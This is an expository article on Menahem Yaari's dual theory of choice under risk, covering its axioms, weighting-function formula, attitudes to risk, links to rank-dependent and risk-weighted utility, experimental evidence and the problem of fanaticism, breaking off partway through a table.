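# Yaari's dual theory of choice under risk

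## Yaari's axiom and the formula that follows from it

The dual theory of choice under risk is a mathematical theory of how a person ranks gambles. The economist Menahem Yaari (1987) derived it in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* by replacing one axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account in decision theory since the 1940s. An expected utility maximiser converts a gamble's payoffs into utilities and averages them using the unaltered probabilities, whereas someone who follows the dual theory leaves the payoffs as amounts of money and converts the probabilities.

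### Expected utility and the independence axiom

A prospect is a gamble, described by its possible payoffs and their probabilities. The oldest way to rank prospects is by expected value, the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. This ranking seems odd when the stakes are large. In *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, Fishburn (1988) describes a bet that a person can make only once, with even chances of gaining $21,000 and losing $20,000. The expected value is a gain of $500, yet refusing seems prudent. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli explained such refusals by supposing that an extra dollar matters less to a person the more she already has. He replaced each amount of money x with its utility u(x), where u rises more and more slowly as x increases. He then ranked prospects by expected utility, the sum of the utilities of the outcomes, each multiplied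 by its probability.

Bernoulli took that formula as his starting point. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from conditions on a person's preferences. The version Fishburn uses has three conditions. First, the person can rank all prospects consistently. Second, no prospect is infinitely better than another, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Third, her preferences obey the independence axiom, by which, if she prefers A to B, she prefers a chance p of A (otherwise C) to the same chance of B (otherwise C).

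Defenders of independence usually treat the gamble as having two stages. The first determines whether she gets C. Both options give the same chance of C, and if she gets it, she is equally well off under either. Her choice matters only if she doesn't get C, and then she gets A or B, which she has already compared.

A person meets the three conditions if and only if they rank prospects by the expected value of some utility function u. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) formalise this result in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*. The function u is unique apart from the choice of its zero and unit.

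### Two reasons to look elsewhere

Under expected utility, a single curve u describes how much a person values additional money and also determines how much risk she will bear. Yaari thought these were "horses of different colors". Losing a sheep hurts a poor farmer more than a rich one because the poor farmer has less wealth. Dislike of uncertainty itself is an attitude toward risk, and a person might have it even if additional money were worth as much to her when rich as when poor.

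Guriev (1999), in *On Microfoundations of the Dual Theory of Choice*, observes that a firm has little reason to value each additional dollar less as its profits grow, at least in the long run. Its u should then be a straight line, which would make it indifferent to risk if it maximised expected utility. Yet there is substantial evidence that firms, even banks, avoid risk. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue instead that u already combines two separable parts, one for the value of money and one for the attitude to pure risk.

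The other reason is empirical. In a common version of an example by the French economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between one million for certain and a prospect with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. The second choice differs from the first only in that an 89% chance of one million is replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so under the independence axiom nobody should switch. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) reported general agreement that expected utility theory does not adequately describe individual choice, because people systematically violate its basic tenets.

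Cominetti and Torrico (2013) note in *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* that the dual theory is one of several theories that came from modifying the independence axiom. John Quiggin had published a closely related theory in 1982.

### The five axioms

Yaari scales all payoffs to the interval from 0 to 1. As EconPort's *The Dual Theory* explains, this means that no prospect can cost a person more than her total wealth and that prizes have a ceiling. He then describes a prospect by a function G, where G(t) is the probability of getting more than t. The graph of G starts at or below 1 and steps or slides down to 0, and the area under it is the expected value. The axioms are these:

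1. Neutrality: a person is indifferent between two prospects with the same G. It makes no difference to her which events bring which payoffs.
2. Complete weak order: she can compare any two prospects, and her comparisons are transitive.
3. Continuity: a small enough change in a prospect does not overturn a strict preference. The area between the old graph and the new one measures the size of the change.
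4. Monotonicity: if one prospect gives at least as high a chance as another of exceeding every amount t, it is at least as good.
5. Dual independence: if she prefers A to B, the preference survives when she averages the payoffs of both, rank by rank and in the same proportions, with those of a third prospect C.

An expected utility maximiser with a continuous, increasing u satisfies the first four axioms, so the two theories differ only in the fifth.

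If each prospect is pictured as a hundred equally likely tickets, sorted from the best payoff to the worst, mixing two prospects rank by rank means taking a weighted average of the two best tickets, then of the two second-best, and so on down. The inverse function G⁻¹(p) is the payoff at position p in this ordering. Mixing G and H with weights a and 1 − a gives the prospect whose inverse is aG⁻¹ + (1 − a)H⁻¹. This averages payoffs at each rank, whereas the mixing in the independence axiom averages probabilities.

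Averaging by rank prevents one bet from hedging another. Suppose X pays 100 if a coin lands heads and Y pays 100 if the same coin lands tails. Half of X plus half of Y is a sure 50. By neutrality X and Y are equally good, and a cautious person might value each at 25. If mixing their payoffs had to preserve value, she would have to value a sure 50 at 25, which is absurd. She could avoid this only by valuing each bet at 50, its expected value, which would rule out caution. Averaged by rank, X and Y give 100 or 0 with equal chance, just as each does alone, so she can still value the average at 25.

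Economists call two prospects comonotonic if there is no pair of circumstances between which one rises and the other falls. Such prospects already move together, so they need no re-sorting. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2012) point out in *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* that averaging their payoffs event by event is the same as averaging their inverse functions. Guriev accordingly restates dual independence as the rule that the value of the sum of two comonotonic prospects is the sum of their values. Neither prospect can offset a bad result in the other, so a person should pay for the pair the sum of what she would pay for each alone. This is a reasonable defence, based on what happens when someone holds two risks at once rather than on the two-stage story behind ordinary independence.

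### The formula

The five axioms hold exactly when there is a continuous, nondecreasing function f such that the person ranks prospects by

V = ∫₀¹ f(G(t)) dt.

The function f is the weighting function. Unless the person is indifferent between all prospects, we can set f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. A sure amount c then has value c, so V is also the sure amount the person finds exactly as good as the prospect.

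The integral adds up thin layers of money. The person gets the layer just above t with probability G(t), and she counts it at f(G(t)) of its face value. If f(p) = p, she counts each layer at its probability, and V is the expected value. The following example uses f(p) = p² and, for convenience, payoffs on a scale from 0 to 100. A prospect pays 0, 40 or 100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Her 0.8 chance of getting the first 40 counts as 0.64, and her 0.3 chance of getting the further 60 counts as 0.09. So V = 0.64 × 40 + 0.09 × 60 = 31, while the expected value is 50.

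The same sum has a second form, which Fishburn sets beside the first. It gives each outcome a decision weight, the difference between two neighbouring values of f:

| Payoff | Probability | Chance of at least this much | Decision weight | Payoff × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 9 |

The total is again 31. In *Dual Theory of Choice with Multivariate Risks*, which extends the theory to payoffs of several kinds at once, Galichon and Henry (2021) describe this form as a weighted sum of quantiles. A quantile is the payoff at a given rank. The weight of an outcome depends on its rank as well as its probability. Here a 0.2 chance of the worst outcome has a weight of 0.36, whereas the same chance of the best outcome would have a weight of only 0.04.

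Mixing payoffs and mixing probabilities give different values. Let X pay 100 or 0 at even odds, so that squaring the probability makes it worth 0.25 × 100 = 25. Averaging its payoffs with a sure 40 gives 70 or 20 at even odds, which is worth 20 + 0.25 × 50 = 32.5, exactly halfway between 25 and 40. A coin flip between X and the sure 40 instead pays 100 with probability 0.25, 40 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.5625 × 40 + 0.0625 × 60 = 26.25. The coin flip halves the chance of receiving 100, which reduces the squared weight on that chance to a quarter of its original value, from 0.25 to 0.0625.

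This is enough to violate the independence axiom. The person prefers X to a sure 24. If we average the payoffs of each with 40, she still prefers the one based on X, by 32.5 to 32. But she prefers a coin flip between 24 and 40, which is worth 28 to her, to a coin flip between X and 40, which is worth 26.25. Someone who makes her choices in sequence may end up worse off because of such reversals, which is the main reason to doubt that the theory describes rational choice.

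The formula can also describe a firm's choices. Guriev considers a firm whose owners want only to maximize expected discounted cash flow. They must decide how much to withdraw before they learn a project's return, and they borrow at a higher interest rate than they earn on savings, so a shortfall costs them more than an equal surplus brings in. If they choose the best withdrawal for each project, they rank projects by a dual formula, with one weight for returns below a cutoff rank and a lower weight for returns above it. Their risk aversion comes from the credit market, even though they value every dollar alike. Owners who can learn the return before deciding how much to withdraw are risk-neutral.

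### Turning the picture on its side

The proof is short because Yaari borrows most of it from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Neutrality lets him treat preferences between prospects as preferences between graphs. Each graph G is a falling curve in a square with payoffs from 0 to 1 along the bottom and probabilities from 0 to 1 up the side. Reflecting the square in its diagonal swaps payoffs and probabilities and turns G into another falling curve, G⁻¹, which is the graph of some other prospect. The three-outcome prospect above, with payoffs scaled back to 0, 0.4 and 1, becomes one that pays 0.8 with probability 0.4 and 0.3 with probability 0.6.

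We next rank reflected prospects in the same order as their originals. Averaging the payoffs of two originals is the same as mixing the probabilities of their reflections, so dual independence for the originals is ordinary independence for the reflections. The ordering property also carries over, as does continuity, because reflection leaves the area between two curves unchanged. The expected utility theorem therefore applies to the reflected prospects and gives a utility function on their payoffs. Those payoffs are probabilities, so this utility function is f, and monotonicity makes it nondecreasing. In the example, the expected utility of the reflection is 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.3² = 0.31, which is the 31 in the table expressed on a scale of 1.

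The shortcut requires payoffs to lie in a fixed interval, because otherwise the reflection would have "probabilities" greater than 1. But the formula can be proved without the shortcut. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński drop the common bound on payoffs and derive both theories from the same two theorems, one about separating convex sets and the other about writing linear functionals as integrals. Guriev proves a version for prospects with no highest or lowest payoff, provided their expected values are finite.

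### What "dual" means

The proof shows one sense in which the theory is dual to expected utility, since the dual value of a prospect is the expected utility of its reflection, with f in the role of u. Chambers, Liu and Wang (2024), in *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions*, find another sense that does not require reflecting the prospect. They compare utility transforms, which replace every payoff x with u(x) and leave the probabilities alone, with probability distortions, which keep the payoffs and reweight them by rank. A utility transform preserves the order of the payoffs and therefore their ranks, so the two operations commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. Chambers and colleagues also prove the converse, that any operation that commutes with every utility transform is a probability distortion, and any that commutes with every distortion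 is a utility transform. Each class therefore determines the other, although the two proofs differ because the roles of payoffs and probabilities are not perfectly symmetric. Taking the expected value after a utility transform gives expected utility, and taking it after a distortion gives the dual theory.

The two theories are still not equivalent. Suppose an expected utility maximiser wants to imitate the person with f(p) = p². The dual value of a bet that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 is f(p). To agree on every such bet, she needs u(f(p)) = p, so her u must be the inverse of f, which is the square root. She then values X at 25, as the dual theory does. Her expected utility for the three-outcome prospect is 0.5 × √0.4 + 0.3, or about 0.616, which is the utility of a sure amount of about 38, whereas the dual value was 31. She would therefore choose the prospect over a sure 35,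 which the person she is imitating would prefer. Since no other u matches the simple bets, no expected utility maximiser can copy all of this person's choices.

Because the dual theory swaps the roles of payoffs and probabilities, each awkward prediction of one theory has a counterpart in the other. Under expected utility, a person who is indifferent between two prospects stays indifferent when the chances of winning in both shrink by the same factor, but experimental subjects often do not. Under the dual theory, the person stays indifferent when the payoffs in both change by the same factor. Someone who finds $25 exactly as good as an even chance of $100 must find $2,500 exactly as good as an even chance of $10,000, provided these payoffs fall within the range the theory covers. Fishburn finds this unattractive both as a description of how people choose and as a standard for how they should.

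## Attitudes to risk, and the link to rank-dependent and risk-weighted utility

In the dual theory, the shape of the weighting function f determines a person's attitude to risk. She is indifferent to risk if f(p) = p. If f(p) is never greater than p, she never values a prospect above its expected value. Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2005), in *More pessimism than greediness*, call this weak risk aversion. Weak risk aversion concerns only choices between a gamble and a sure amount. A person is strongly risk-averse if she also dislikes every mean-preserving spread, a change that spreads out a prospect's payoffs without changing its expected value.

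### Convexity and risk aversion

In the example of the hundred equally likely tickets, sorted from best to worst, the k-th best ticket has weight f(k/100) − f((k − 1)/100). A simple mean-preserving spread takes a dollar from one ticket and adds it to a better one. If f is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as p increases, the weights increase down the list. The spread then moves the dollar from a ticket with more weight to one with less, so the value of the prospect falls. If f is not convex, some better ticket has more weight than a worse one, and she will welcome a transfer from the worse ticket to the better one. Strong risk aversion therefore requires a convex f. This result does not depend on her utility for money, so she can dislike risk while valuing each extra dollar equally.

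Under expected utility, weak and strong risk aversion are equivalent, since both hold exactly when u is concave, meaning that it flattens as wealth grows. They differ in the dual theory, as an example from Chateauneuf and colleagues shows. One prospect pays 0, 2,000, 2,000 or 4,000 with equal chances, and a more spread-out one pays 0, 1,000, 3,000 or 4,000. Someone with f(p) = p² values them at 1,250 and 1,125, so she dislikes the spread. Someone whose f is 0.1, 0.45 and 0.6 at probabilities of a quarter, a half and three quarters is weakly risk-averse, because f stays below p. But she values the first prospect at 1,400 and the second at 1,600, so she is not strongly risk-averse.

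Suppose we add to a prospect X a gamble Z that has an expected value of zero and is comonotonic with X, so that Z pays most when X pays most. Every weakly risk-averse follower of the dual theory finds the resulting spread, X + Z, no better than X, because the values of comonotonic prospects add up and Z on its own is worth at most zero to her.

A person with the function p² values a prospect at the expected value of the worse of two independent draws from it, because the chance that both draws exceed t is G(t)². Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2018), in *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, use averages of this kind to build a measure of risk that plays the same role in the dual theory as the variance does in expected utility.

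### Can expected utility separate the two attitudes?

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first but doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory gives both of them a concave u, and Yaari objected that the theory doesn't separate people's attitudes to risk from their attitudes to wealth.

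Alaoui and Penta reply with a thought experiment in which a person can trade money against a second good, y, when no risk is involved. She values an amount of money m together with y at v(m) + y, and her preferences among money gambles do not depend on how much y she has. If she maximises expected utility, her utility function must have the form u(m) = g(v(m)), where g is either a straight line or an exponential curve with a single parameter α. The function v describes the value of money to her, and α describes her attitude to pure risk. Alice has a curved v and can have an α of zero, while Bob has a straight v and a positive α.

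This is a good answer to the claim that expected utility must fuse the two attitudes, although choices among money gambles reveal only u, and separating its parts requires further evidence about a good like y. But the decomposition does not change the predictions of expected utility. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about someone who, at every level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If she maximises expected utility with a concave u, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. The theorem holds whatever the reason u is concave, so it applies to both Bob and Alice.

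The dual theory has no such consequence. With f(½) = 0.47, a person values the smaller bet at −100 + 0.47 × 210 = −1.3 and refuses it, but she accepts the larger one if the possible gain exceeds about $1,128.

### The paradoxes

Many people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Dividing both chances of winning in the first pair by four gives the second pair, so these preferences together violate the independence axiom.

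The function f(p) = p/(2 − p) produces the reversal. An 80% chance of 4,000 is worth two thirds of 4,000, or about 2,667, so the person prefers a sure 3,000. But a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth about 444, and a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth about 429, so she prefers the chance of 4,000. Convexity alone is not enough to produce the reversal. With f(p) = p², the person values the 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,560 and takes the sure 3,000. She values the 20% chance of 4,000 at 160 and the 25% chance of 3,000 at 187.5, so she takes the chance of 3,000. No power function produces the reversal, because the ratio of f(0.2) to f(0.25) equals the ratio of f(0.8) to f(1).

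Chateauneuf and colleagues place p/(2 − p) in a family of functions, p/(p + (1 − p)P), where P is an index of pessimism and equals 2 in this case. A person with such a function multiplies the odds against winning by P. With P = 2, odds of 1 to 4 against winning become 2 to 4, so a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of two thirds.

Making the usual Allais choices requires much more pessimism. A person prefers the certain million to the gamble with a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing only if f(0.99) + 4f(0.1) is less than 1. At P = 2 the sum is about 1.19, so she takes the gamble. At P = 10, where f(p) = p/(10 − 9p), the sum is 0.95 and she takes the certain million. In the other choice she values a 10% chance of five million at about 55,000 and an 11% chance of one million at about 12,000, so she makes both of the usual choices. But she also values an even chance of 100 at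 about 9, which is hard to believe. The family fits the Allais choices only when P is above about 6.8, and even at 6.8 she values an even chance of 100 at only about 13.

Other convex functions do better. One example is f(p) = 0.7p up to a probability of 0.99, followed by a steep rise to 1. It also gives both Allais choices, and it values an even chance of 100 at 35. The drawback is that it puts almost a third of the total weight on the last percentage point of probability, from 0.99 to 1.

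### The price of linear payoffs

Adding the same amount to every payoff or scaling all payoffs equally leaves preferences unchanged, because the dual value V becomes aV + b when each payoff x becomes ax + b. A person with f(p) = p² accepts a 50–50 bet only if the gain is more than three times the loss, whatever the stakes or her wealth. Under expected utility, she may refuse a bet at one scale and accept it at another. Yaari separated the attitude to risk from the attitude to wealth by fixing the attitude to wealth, so in his theory losing a sheep hurts a poor farmer and a rich one equally.

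Investment choices show the same rigidity. Suppose a person divides her savings between a safe asset that returns 3% and a risky one that gains 50% or loses 10% at even odds. If f(p) = p², she values the risky return at −10 + 0.25 × 60 = 5%. Each dollar she moves into the risky asset adds the same benefit, so she moves all of them. If the possible gain drops to 40%, she values the risky return at 2.5% and invests nothing in it, though its expected value is still 15%. She accepts a mixture only when she values the two assets exactly equally. With two risky assets, she may prefer to hold both, because one may hedge the other and a convex f means she values the reduction in risk.

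The amount an expected utility maximiser with a smooth u would pay to avoid a small even bet shrinks with the square of the stake, so she will always put at least a little into an asset whose expected return beats the safe one. A follower of the dual theory with p² would pay half the stake to avoid an even bet, however small the stake. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2021), in *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability*, point out, following work by Segal and Spivak, that this kind of risk aversion can explain why some people avoid risky assets with positive expected returns. It can also explain why people buy full insurance at more than the expected loss. With p², a 10% chance of losing $1,000 is as bad as a sure loss of $190, so she will pay up to $190 for full cover. The dual theory can therefore explain why some people stay out of the stock market altogether, but not why an ordinary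 investor puts a third of her savings into shares.

### Rank-dependent utility

The obvious remedy is to allow payoffs to have a curved utility as well. Rank-dependent utility does so. If a prospect has payoffs x₁ to xₙ, from worst to best, its value is

V = u(x₁) + Σ f(Pᵢ) [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed from i = 2 to n,

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least xᵢ. With u(x) = x this is Yaari's formula, and with f(p) = p it is expected utility. The three-outcome prospect from the previous section was worth 31 under the dual theory with p² and about 38 under expected utility with a square-root u. Someone with both functions finds it as good as a sure 19.

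Quiggin's 1982 theory, anticipated utility, uses this formula to describe how people actually choose. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, recounts how Quiggin arrived at it. Psychologists had long experimented with transforming the probability of each outcome separately, which leads to absurd results. For example, if we square each probability, an even chance of 100 or 101 is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25, about half as much as a sure 100, though it never pays less than 100. Quiggin saw that one should transform the probability of getting a given outcome or anything better. Squaring that probability makes the same prospect worth 100 + 0.25 × 1 = 100.25.

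A curved u reduces the pessimism needed to explain the Allais choices. With f(p) = p², a person makes both choices if the utility of five million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of one million. Square-root utility gives a ratio of about 2.24, well within that range, while the dual theory requires a ratio of 5, which is outside it. Curvature also makes choices depend on wealth again and allows an investor to hold a mixture of safe and risky assets.

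The two functions can partly offset each other. Chateauneuf and colleagues measure the "greediness" of u by the largest factor by which an extra dollar is worth more to a person when she is richer. A concave u has a greediness of 1. They prove that she dislikes every comonotonic spread exactly when her index of pessimism is at least as large as her greediness. The index of pessimism for f(p) = p² is 2, so a person with that function can value extra dollars up to twice as much when rich and still dislike such spreads. Strong risk aversion doesn't allow this offsetting, because it requires both a concave u and a convex f.

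Wakker extended Yaari's axiomatic result to curved utility and showed how to measure u without knowing f. Suppose that, at even odds, a person is indifferent between "100 or 20" and "130 or 10", and also between "130 or 20" and "170 or 10". The better outcome has the same rank in all four prospects, and so does the worse one, so their decision weights stay the same. Raising the better outcome from 100 to 130 exactly makes up for lowering the worse one from 20 to 10, and so does raising it from 130 to 170. The two increases therefore add the same amount of utility. Wakker argues that utilities measured this way can have a meaning outside gambling, for example in judgments about welfare. He also proved that f is convex exactly when the person never ranks a random mixture of two prospects above both of them.

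Wakker acknowledged weaknesses in the theory, and thought the most serious was that decision weights change abruptly when outcomes change rank. For example, if the weighting function is p² and a gamble offers an even chance of 50 or some other amount, the other amount has a weight of 0.75 if it is 49, but 0.25 if it is 51. Wakker thought this ad hoc, and concluded that the theory can only approximate either real psychology or a perfect standard of choice.

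### Experimental tests

Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, tested the rival formulas directly. They asked 80 people to choose between two gambles in each of 100 questions, and repeated the questions on a second occasion. They then fitted expected utility and a range of alternatives, including Yaari's theory, to each person's answers. Rank-dependent utility contains both expected utility and the dual theory as special cases, so it can hardly fit worse than either. The test is whether it fits better by more than its extra parameters alone would explain. For many subjects, Orme and Hey could not establish that the generalisations were superior to expected utility.

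Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, pooled 23 data sets from earlier experiments. Expected utility fitted well when the two gambles in a pair had the same possible payoffs and badly when they did not. The possible payoffs differ in the first Allais choice, where one option is a certain million. Wakker (1994) found no very convincing empirical support for rank-dependent utility, and noted that experimenters disagreed about whether people distort all probabilities or mainly those next to 0 and 1. The evidence has since improved. Eeckhoudt and Laeven cite experiments by Harrison and Swarthout in which rank-dependent utility seems to be the most important descriptive alternative to expected utility. These results do not specifically support Yaari's theory, which is the special case of rank-dependent utility in which utility is a straight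 line.

Experimental evidence counts against a convex f more than against the dual formula itself. Tversky and Kahneman found that people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss likely. With a convex f, a 5% chance of $100 is worth at most $5, so a convex f cannot explain why people pay more. A function that lies above p for small probabilities and below p for large ones can reproduce all four tendencies, even with linear payoffs. A person with such a function is not risk-averse in either the weak or the strong sense.

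### Buchak's argument from means and ends

These experiments don't directly show how people ought to choose. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends the rank-dependent formula as a standard of rational choice, calling it risk-weighted expected utility. Unlike Quiggin, who took probabilities as given, Buchak derives them, along with u and f, from the person's preferences.

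Buchak starts from the idea that decision theory is about choosing means to one's ends. A person has to judge how much she values each possible outcome, which gives her u, and how likely each action is to bring it about, which gives her probabilities. Buchak argues that these judgments do not settle what she should do. If one action guarantees something fairly good and another offers a small chance of something much better, two people who agree on all the values and probabilities can still disagree about which serves their ends better, because one gives priority to a secure minimum and the other to a high maximum. The function f represents this third judgment, about how much priority to give each. It is neither a belief that things will go badly nor a desire to avoid risk for its own sake. Expected utility theory requires everyone to make this judgment the same way, with f(p) = p, and Buchak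 sees no more reason for this than for requiring everyone to have the same desires.

The idea of means and ends also limits f. If an action might lead to a better outcome and is otherwise no worse, that possibility has to count in its favour. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that this is why Buchak requires f to be strictly increasing. Yaari's axioms allow f to be flat over some range of probabilities, where an improvement may not increase the action's value.

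Defenders of expected utility can reconcile the theory with the Allais choices by counting regret as part of the outcome. Someone who gives up a certain million and wins nothing will feel regret, so on this view her "nothing" differs from the "nothing" in the other choice, and she has not violated independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) records the standard worry that decision theory becomes trivial if we can always redescribe the outcomes to fit the choice. It also lists objections to Buchak's side, including that people who reject independence will sometimes turn down free information. Buchak's argument does establish that beliefs and desires alone do not dictate averaging. But an opponent can grant this and still hold that rationality requires independence, in which case only f(p) = p is permissible.

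### Infinite weights

Buchak's theory cannot quite accommodate maximin, the most cautious rule, which ranks prospects by their worst outcomes. The formula yields maximin only if f(p) is 0 for every p below 1. This f is not strictly increasing, and it makes a person indifferent between a sure $0 and a 99% chance of $100.

Easwaran removes the difficulty by letting f take values outside the interval from 0 to 1. Using another finite interval only rescales the weights and leaves preferences unchanged, but an infinite interval allows new preferences. For instance, the function −log(1 − p) is strictly increasing and goes to infinity as p approaches 1, so the worst outcome gets infinite weight. A person with this function always prefers the prospect with the better minimum. If the minimums are equal, they cancel, and she compares the rest with finite weights, so she takes the 99% chance of $100.

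People who give infinite weight to the worst outcome can still differ in how cautious they are about the other outcomes. Easwaran compares an even chance of 2 or 0 with a prospect that pays 2, x or 0 with probability 1/3 each. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between them when x is 1. Someone who gives the worst outcome infinite weight is indifferent when x is about 0.83 if her weighting function is −log(1 − p), and when x is about 0.73 if it is tan(πp/2).

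If f goes to infinity at both ends, the best outcome gets infinite weight too, and the rule does not rank two prospects when one has the higher maximum and the other the higher minimum. Easwaran's rules still require every improvement to count, but they give up two of Buchak's axioms, which are meant to prevent any outcome from having infinite weight. This is a considerable loss, because a person who follows the maximin version will refuse any prospect whose worst outcome is slightly below that of the alternative, however improbable that outcome is and however good the others are.

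## Does the dual theory avoid fanaticism?

Very improbable good outcomes can decide a choice, just as very improbable bad ones do under maximin. Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than any given sure good if the outcome is good enough. Expected value maximisers must accept this view if payoffs can grow without limit. The dual theory might seem to avoid it, since a cautious person gives a small chance of a large gain less weight than its probability.

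### A chain of deals

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a person who will die tonight unless she uses her ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, so that the nth swap gives her 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and reduces its probability by a thousandth, so each looks like a good trade. After 50,000 swaps, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

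Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such prospects is reckless (their word for fanatical), timid or non-transitive. Under a timid theory, there is some payoff for which no increase in size can make up for a slight fall in probability. Under a non-transitive theory, a person can prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A. If a larger payoff can always make up for a slightly lower probability, a series of improvements leads from a sure good to a tiny chance of a vast one. Transitivity then makes the last prospect better than the first, so the theory is reckless. Yaari's axioms include transitivity, so the dual theory must be reckless or timid.

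### Why caution is not enough

A chance p of saving y lives, and otherwise none, is worth f(p) × y. If f(p) is positive, this is better than saving x lives for certain whenever y is greater than x/f(p), however large x is. The dual theory is therefore fanatical whenever f is positive at every positive probability. Caution only raises the number of lives required. With f(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance has a weight of one in a trillion, so it must offer more than a trillion lives to beat saving one life for certain. An expected value maximiser would require more than a million. Each of the devil's swaps multiplies V by 10 × 0.999², or about 9.98, so a person with this function accepts all 50,000.

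Some functions fall toward zero much faster. With f(p) = e^(1 − 1/p), she stops after about 7,700 swaps, when her chance of living is about 1 in 2,300. By then, a tenfold increase in the payoff no longer makes up for the extra risk. But the devil can persuade her to continue by raising the payoff more than tenfold.

The usual way to avoid fanaticism is to use a bounded utility function. If the utility of extra years has an upper limit, a tiny chance of them can never be worth much. Beckstead and Thomas show that risk-weighted expected utility also needs such a bound, since f(p)u(y) otherwise grows without limit. They discuss Buchak's theory and its origin in Quiggin's, rather than Yaari's, but their argument also applies to the dual theory, where u(y) = y has no upper bound. A person could measure payoffs in some bounded quantity instead of lives or years, but this would in effect bring back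 a curved utility function.

Yaari's theorem covers only payoffs within fixed limits, which rule out arbitrarily large goods, so it does not settle the matter by itself. We can extend it by applying it with a ceiling of a thousand lives, then a million, and so on. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms under every ceiling, the same f must represent them each time, because her choices under the lowest ceiling already determine f. Every deal in the devil's chain lies below some ceiling, so this extension is enough for the argument.

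Guriev's version for unlimited payoffs requires the slope of f to be bounded. This excludes √p, for example, which can give infinite value to a prospect with an expected value of only 2. Guriev discusses Yaari's theory but not fanaticism.

Fanaticism also leads to trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 if a coin first lands heads on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Its expected value is infinite. The weighting function p² reduces its value to 3, but the value is infinite again if the payoffs are 4, 16, 64 and so on. An agent with this weighting function then prefers the gamble to every outcome it could produce, so whatever it pays, she would rather exchange her winnings for a fresh gamble of the same kind. Beckstead and Thomas show how to build such a gamble for any reckless theory, assuming that a prospect is at least as good as another if it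 does at least as well whatever happens.

### Weighting functions with a threshold

The remaining way to avoid fanaticism is to let f be zero up to some threshold. Yaari's axioms allow this, but Buchak's formal theory does not, because it requires f to be strictly increasing.

Suppose f is zero up to a probability of 1% and then rises in a straight line to 1, so f(p) = (p − 0.01)/0.99 above 1%. This function is convex, so the person is strongly risk-averse. A 1% chance of saving any number of lives is worth nothing to her. A 1.01% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth about a tenth of a life, so she prefers it to a 1% chance of saving everyone on Earth. She accepts the devil's first 4,602 swaps and refuses the next, which would take her chance of living below 1%. She therefore avoids fanaticism, but she still gives up a sure year of life for a barely 1% chance of living.

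The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should ignore outcomes with very small probabilities. If we apply this rule to each outcome separately, what we ignore depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Ten happy years could unfold in so many ways that each is very improbable, and we would have to ignore them all. The dual theory avoids this problem because f applies to the probability of getting more than a given amount.

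The dual theory violates strict dominance if it ignores extreme outcomes with small probabilities. A person who ignores them up to a threshold of 1% is indifferent between saving one life for certain and saving that life with an added 1% chance of saving a million more. Beckstead and Thomas repair this with a rule they call tail discounting. The person sets aside the best and worst outcomes of each prospect, up to a small probability at each end, and compares the expected values of what remains. If these are equal, the outcomes set aside break the tie. This amounts to giving the extremes infinitesimal weights, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number.

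Tail discounting restores strict dominance but violates Yaari's continuity axiom. The added chance of saving a million people is now better than nothing, but any sure benefit, even one extra minute of life for one person, outweighs it. An arbitrarily small change can therefore reverse a strict preference.

Beckstead and Thomas have further objections to timid theories. In one example, a winning raffle ticket triggers a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. A new mechanism would save 10,000, but about one time in a hundred it would malfunction and save only 999. The new mechanism seems clearly better. But if the ticket has a 1.01% chance of winning, a person with the 1% threshold rejects it, because the chance of saving more than 999 people falls to 1%, which she ignores. A long enough series of such changes creates a problem for any timid theory, wherever its thresholds lie.

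Another objection concerns lives she cannot affect. Suppose she can create lives in our galaxy in one of two ways, and a distant galaxy may also contain 1,000 lives:

| | Probability 1% | Probability 0.01% | Probability 98.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
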